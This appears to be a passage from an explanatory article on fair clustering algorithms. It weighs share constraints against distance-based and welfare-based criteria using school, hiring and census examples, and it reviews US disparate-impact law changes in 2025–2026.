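|---|---|---|---|
| One school in each neighbourhood, no mixing | 0 km | 0 km | 0 km |
| One school in each neighbourhood, half of each group swaps | 5 km | 5 km | 2,000 km |
| Both schools halfway, fully mixed | 5 km | 5 km | 2,000 km |
| Both schools in the blue neighbourhood, fully mixed | 0 km | 10 km | 2,000 km |

If a mixed school is worth less to a pupil than 5 km of travel, mixing leaves both groups worse off on average. If it is worth more, both groups gain, at least in plans that share the travel equally. The constraint does not account for how much pupils value a mixed school. Dickerson and colleagues note that race and place of residence are often correlated, so real cities can face this trade-off.

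The three mixed plans have the same k-median cost and the same shares, but they divide the travel between the groups very differently. Dickerson and colleagues give a similar example, in which one fair clustering keeps the blue points close to their centres and another, with about the same cost, favours the red points. An algorithm may return either. They add that researchers almost never measure the increase in cost for each group separately.

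When the groups differ in size, the optimal clustering usually favours the larger one. Suppose the town has 320 blue and 80 red pupils, and every school must be 20% red. k-median puts each centre in the blue neighbourhood, so red pupils travel 10 km and blue pupils don't travel at all. k-means puts each centre at the mean of its cluster, so red pupils travel 8 km and blue pupils 2 km. A constraint meant to help a minority can therefore place most of the burden on its members. Reporting the average distance for each group would reveal this with almost no extra computation.

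### Mixing only where it is worth the distance

Esmaeili and colleagues' cost budget, described earlier, limits the total distance people travel but not who travels. In the town example, a budget of 2,000 km allows all three mixed plans. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* makes the same objection.

Dickerson and colleagues prefer to maximise the benefit directly. They prove that this can be better for both groups than a share constraint, using a town with two regions and four clusters. A person's benefit is

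$$(3r - \text{distance}) + 3r \cdot \text{balance of the cluster}$$

where r is a fixed length. In the first region the groups live far apart, so mixing puts people about 7r from their centres. In the second they live close together, and mixing puts people at most 2r away.

| Plan | Benefit in region 1 | Benefit in region 2 | Average for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix every cluster | at most −r | at most 5r | at most 2r |
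| Mix no cluster | at most 2r | at most 2r | at most 2r |
| Mix only in region 2 | 2r | at least 4r | at least 3r |

The result depends on how much people value balance. If a fully balanced cluster is worth w instead of 3r, mixing region 1 is worthwhile only when w is above 6r, while mixing region 2 is worthwhile whenever w is above r. The theorem shows that one rule for all clusters can be wasteful, but not that mixing is usually harmful. MR-fairness allows selective mixing, but the analyst still has to decide how many clusters must represent each group.

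*Welfare-Centric Clustering* turns the proposal into an algorithm. In the k-median version, the cost to group g is

$$\frac{\lambda \sum_{j \in X_g} d(j,\varphi(j)) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_C |C|\,\nu(g,C)}{|X_g|}$$

where ν(g, C) is how far the group's share of cluster C lies outside its permitted range, and λ sets the weight on distance. To minimise the cost to the worst-off group, the algorithm first chooses centres that keep every group's average distance low. It then solves a linear program for the assignment and rounds each group separately.

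Choosing λ means deciding how much travel a more balanced cluster is worth. With 200 pupils in each group and a target share of exactly half, separate schools give each group a cost of 1 − λ, and schools halfway along the road give each a cost of 5λ. Mixed schools therefore have the lower cost when λ is below 1/6. If the city measures distance in metres instead, the cut-off drops to 1/5,001. In tests on three datasets with λ = 0.5, the algorithm gave the worst-off group a lower cost than ordinary k-means, the cost-budget method and a method that equalises distances. This is encouraging, but the tests scored every method by the new objective, so they do not show that people would prefer the resulting clusters.

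### When the cluster determines the outcome

The strongest argument for share constraints applies when everyone in a cluster gets the same treatment. If each group makes up at least 25% of every cluster, it also makes up at least 25% of the people who receive any given outcome. This follows from the merging property, and it holds even if someone decides the outcomes later for reasons the analyst could not foresee.

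When the outcomes are known in advance, a weaker constraint is enough. *Fair Labeled Clustering* (Esmaeili and Dickerson, 2022) applies the required shares to each outcome, such as "hire", "short-list" or "reject", rather than to each cluster. Suppose an employer sorts 400 job applicants into four clusters of 100, which contain 80, 20, 70 and 30 women. If the employer interviews the first two clusters and rejects the others, women make up half of each outcome, and nobody has to change clusters. A 40% minimum in every cluster would force many applicants to move.

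The weaker rule protects women only as long as the outcomes stay fixed. If the employer later decides to interview only the second cluster, 20% of the interviewees are women. Requiring the minimum share for every possible choice of clusters would be equivalent to the every-cluster rule, because the employer could choose any single cluster.

Outcome shares are also easier to compute. When the centres and their outcomes are fixed and the number of outcomes is small, the optimal assignment takes polynomial time, whereas fair assignment under the every-cluster rule is NP-hard. With two outcomes and exact proportions, a simple method suffices:

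1. Assign everyone to the nearest centre with the negative outcome.
2. In each group, rank the members by how much the cost would fall if they moved to the nearest centre with the positive outcome.
3. Move people from the top of each ranking in blocks that have the overall proportions, and stop when a block no longer lowers the cost.

Esmaeili and Dickerson tested the approach on 32,561 census records with five racial groups. They treated each cluster as an audience and gave the positive outcome, an advertisement for an expensive item, to clusters whose centres had high capital gains. Compared with nearest-centre assignment, meeting the shares for each outcome raised the clustering objective by as little as 0.6%, while meeting them in every cluster raised it by up to 70%. The gap was smaller on credit-card data. These results suggest that much of the increase comes from protecting against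 decisions that the organisation may never make.

An organisation can also draw lots to decide which clusters get which outcome. In the hiring example, interviewing two clusters chosen at random gives every applicant the same chance of an interview, and on average half of the interviewees are women. But a single draw doesn't guarantee representation, because it can pick the first and third clusters, with 75% women, or the second and fourth, with 25%.

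### Equal distances instead of equal shares

Other work compares the groups' distances rather than their shares. Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, minimise the highest average squared distance of any group. They found that ordinary k-means on the Adult census data gave women an average up to 15% higher than men's, and Asian and Pacific Islander people an average up to four times that of white people. Their algorithm, Fair-Lloyd, still assigns each point to its nearest centre but changes how the centres move. With two groups, each centre is placed on the line between the two groups' means in the cluster, and a quick search finds the positions that minimise the larger average.

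The town with two neighbourhoods shows how this goal conflicts with equal shares. Putting a school in each neighbourhood is ideal by the distance criterion, since both groups travel an average distance of zero, but the schools are completely segregated. Putting both schools in the blue neighbourhood gives perfect shares but the largest possible gap in travel. Ghadiri and colleagues give a less extreme example, where requiring proportional shares favours the clustering that leaves one group much farther from its centres.

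Distance to the centre matters most when the group's members benefit from the centre itself, such as a nearby fire station or a typical customer who resembles them. If the benefit comes from the other members or from a decision about the whole cluster, the group's share of the cluster matters most. Schools involve both kinds of benefit, so neither distance nor share is enough to judge that example.

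### Clusters as input to another model

Analysts often cluster data so they can use the clusters in a later step. Share constraints can harm that step by grouping dissimilar points together.

Clustering is often used to detect anomalies by flagging points far from their centres. Dickerson and colleagues describe a dataset in which nearly all the points lie close together, but a small group of blue points lies far to the right. In a version with 1,000 points, the small group has 50. Ordinary clustering gives these 50 their own centre, and the detector flags no points. The best clustering in which every cluster is half blue assigns them to a distant centre, so the detector flags all 50. Dickerson and colleagues suggest running anomaly detection on an ordinary clustering instead.

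Another use of clustering is to train a simple classifier for each cluster, assuming that similar people follow similar patterns. In one illustration, a straight line separates two classes without error in each of three ordinary clusters. Mixing the groups puts people with different dividing lines into the same cluster, so one straight line per cluster is no longer enough. More generally, making the first step of a process fair does not guarantee a fair final result.

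Dickerson and colleagues also object to using diabetes records to test fair clustering. Medical differences between racial groups or between women and men may be what a doctor needs to see, and balanced clusters could hide them. A share constraint is a poor choice when clustering is meant to show how groups differ.

### Unknown, wrong and missing labels

All these methods need data on who belongs to which group. When the labels are uncertain, the method of Esmaeili and colleagues applies the bounds to each group's expected share of a cluster, calculated from estimated membership probabilities. With two groups, rounding changes a group's expected count in a cluster by at most one.

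The actual count can differ by much more. Suppose each of 100 people in a cluster has a 30% chance of belonging to the group, independently of the others. The expected count is 30, but the actual count is usually between 21 and 39 and falls below 30 nearly half the time.

Inaccurate probabilities are a worse problem. Suppose a town has 100 people on its left side and 100 on its right, 60 people on the left belong to the group, and the model gives everyone a probability of 30%. If each side becomes a cluster, both have an expected share of 30%, which satisfies the rule, but the actual shares are 60% and zero. The probabilities have to be accurate within each cluster, not just on average. Dickerson and colleagues say that complete knowledge of the probabilities is a strong assumption and that a guarantee is weak if it holds only in expectation.

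Wrong labels cause a similar problem. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a cluster with no minority members will appear to be about 10% minority. Fair assignment probably makes this worse, because it moves the people whose reassignment adds least to the clustering objective. A man recorded as a woman by mistake is likely to resemble the other men in the data, so assigning him to a cluster of men raises its recorded share of women while adding little to the objective.

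The same preference for moves that raise the clustering objective least also affects people whose labels are correct. A cluster of high earners can reach its minimum share of women by taking in the highest-earning women from other clusters, who are the least typical of the group, while low-paid women stay where they were. An analyst can add a constraint for low-paid women, but the number of possible subgroups grows very quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes/no attributes define 59,048 subgroups if each attribute can be yes, no or ignored. No practical set of constraints covers them all, so some subgroups will be protected only if an analyst notices the problem.

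### Who sets alpha

Researchers usually derive alpha from the data. Dickerson and colleagues call it reasonable to keep the bounds close to a group's overall share, such as 40% to 60% for a group that makes up half the data. This default is convenient, but it doesn't account for how much distance the group's members would accept in exchange for this representation. In the town with two neighbourhoods, only the pupils and their parents know whether a mixed school is worth 5 km of travel.

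Dickerson and colleagues recommend asking the people affected, and cite surveys that have done so for other fairness rules in machine learning. An organisation could show people several plans, with each group's shares and average distance, and let them compare. This would be more informative than asking them for a value of alpha, which is hard to interpret without the resulting distances.

The other common default, a tolerance of 20%, comes from US employment regulation. Its legal basis has weakened considerably since 2025.

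### Disparate impact law in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 required US federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Justice Department and the Energy Department withdrew their disparate impact guidance that year, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

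In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its rules on credit discrimination, effective July 21. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) writes that the bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact claims at all. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was withdrawing its own disparate impact provisions (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July, arguing that the old standard had pushed schools into racial balancing, and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August.

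The 80% rule may be withdrawn next. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind those guidelines. The National Law Review describes a government agenda that projected final action on part of the guidelines for November 2026, effective January 2027.

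These changes concern federal enforcement, not the statutes. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, is unconstitutional. But the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The credit rule also faces challenges in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on October 29.

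### Whether the constraint itself is open to challenge

Enforcing a minimum share for a racial group makes race a factor in assigning people to clusters. Two applicants with identical records can end up in different clusters because one cluster has too few members of one applicant's group. If the clusters determine who gets a job or a loan, the applicant who loses out could claim intentional discrimination, which remains illegal even if disparate-impact law changes.

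The current administration takes a similar view. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote that the old reading of disparate impact "functions as a qualified racial-proportionality mandate" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026) and drives employers to unlawful race-based decisions. The Federal Trade Commission gave much the same reason for dropping its disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The law firm Steptoe notes that the new credit rule also prohibits or restricts special lending programmes that select customers by race, sex or religion.

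In *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007), the US Supreme Court struck down two plans that assigned pupils to schools partly by race. The Louisville plan kept Black enrolment in most schools between 15% and 50%, which is a minimum and a maximum share for each cluster. Justice Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, would have let districts consider the make-up of neighbourhoods when choosing school sites and drawing attendance zones. By that reasoning, placing schools between neighbourhoods is legally safer than using each pupil's race to assign a school.

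Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* explains that voluntary affirmative action plans remain possible, but employers have lost the federal guidelines that used to protect them. In the United States, an organisation that clusters people for jobs, loans or school places takes a legal risk by enforcing racial shares, but may still face private or state claims if it ignores those shares. Limits on news outlets, languages or advertisers don't raise this problem, because civil rights law does not protect these groups.

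### Evidence of real use

Most of the evidence on fair clustering comes from old public datasets. Dickerson and colleagues note that some are around two decades old, that researchers rarely explain why clustering suits the data, and that different papers apply different algorithms to the same records. They call the lack of demonstrated applications a weakness of the field. Four years earlier, *Whither Fair Clustering?* (P, 2020) had called the research parochial and urged researchers to use knowledge of what happens after clustering. Vakilian's survey, *An algorithmic perspective on fair clustering*, does not cover deployment.

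Dickerson and colleagues single out one detailed application, a 2023 study by Abbasi and colleagues that used fair clustering methods to reduce racial disparities in access to polling places in Florida and North Carolina. Its goal is closer to equal distances than to minimum shares. None of the experiments described so far followed people to see whether a minimum share had improved their schooling, their chance of a loan or anything else. Dickerson and colleagues propose a more convincing test, which is to find a case where a clustering is known to have treated a group badly, apply the fair method to the same data, and measure whether the group's welfare improves.
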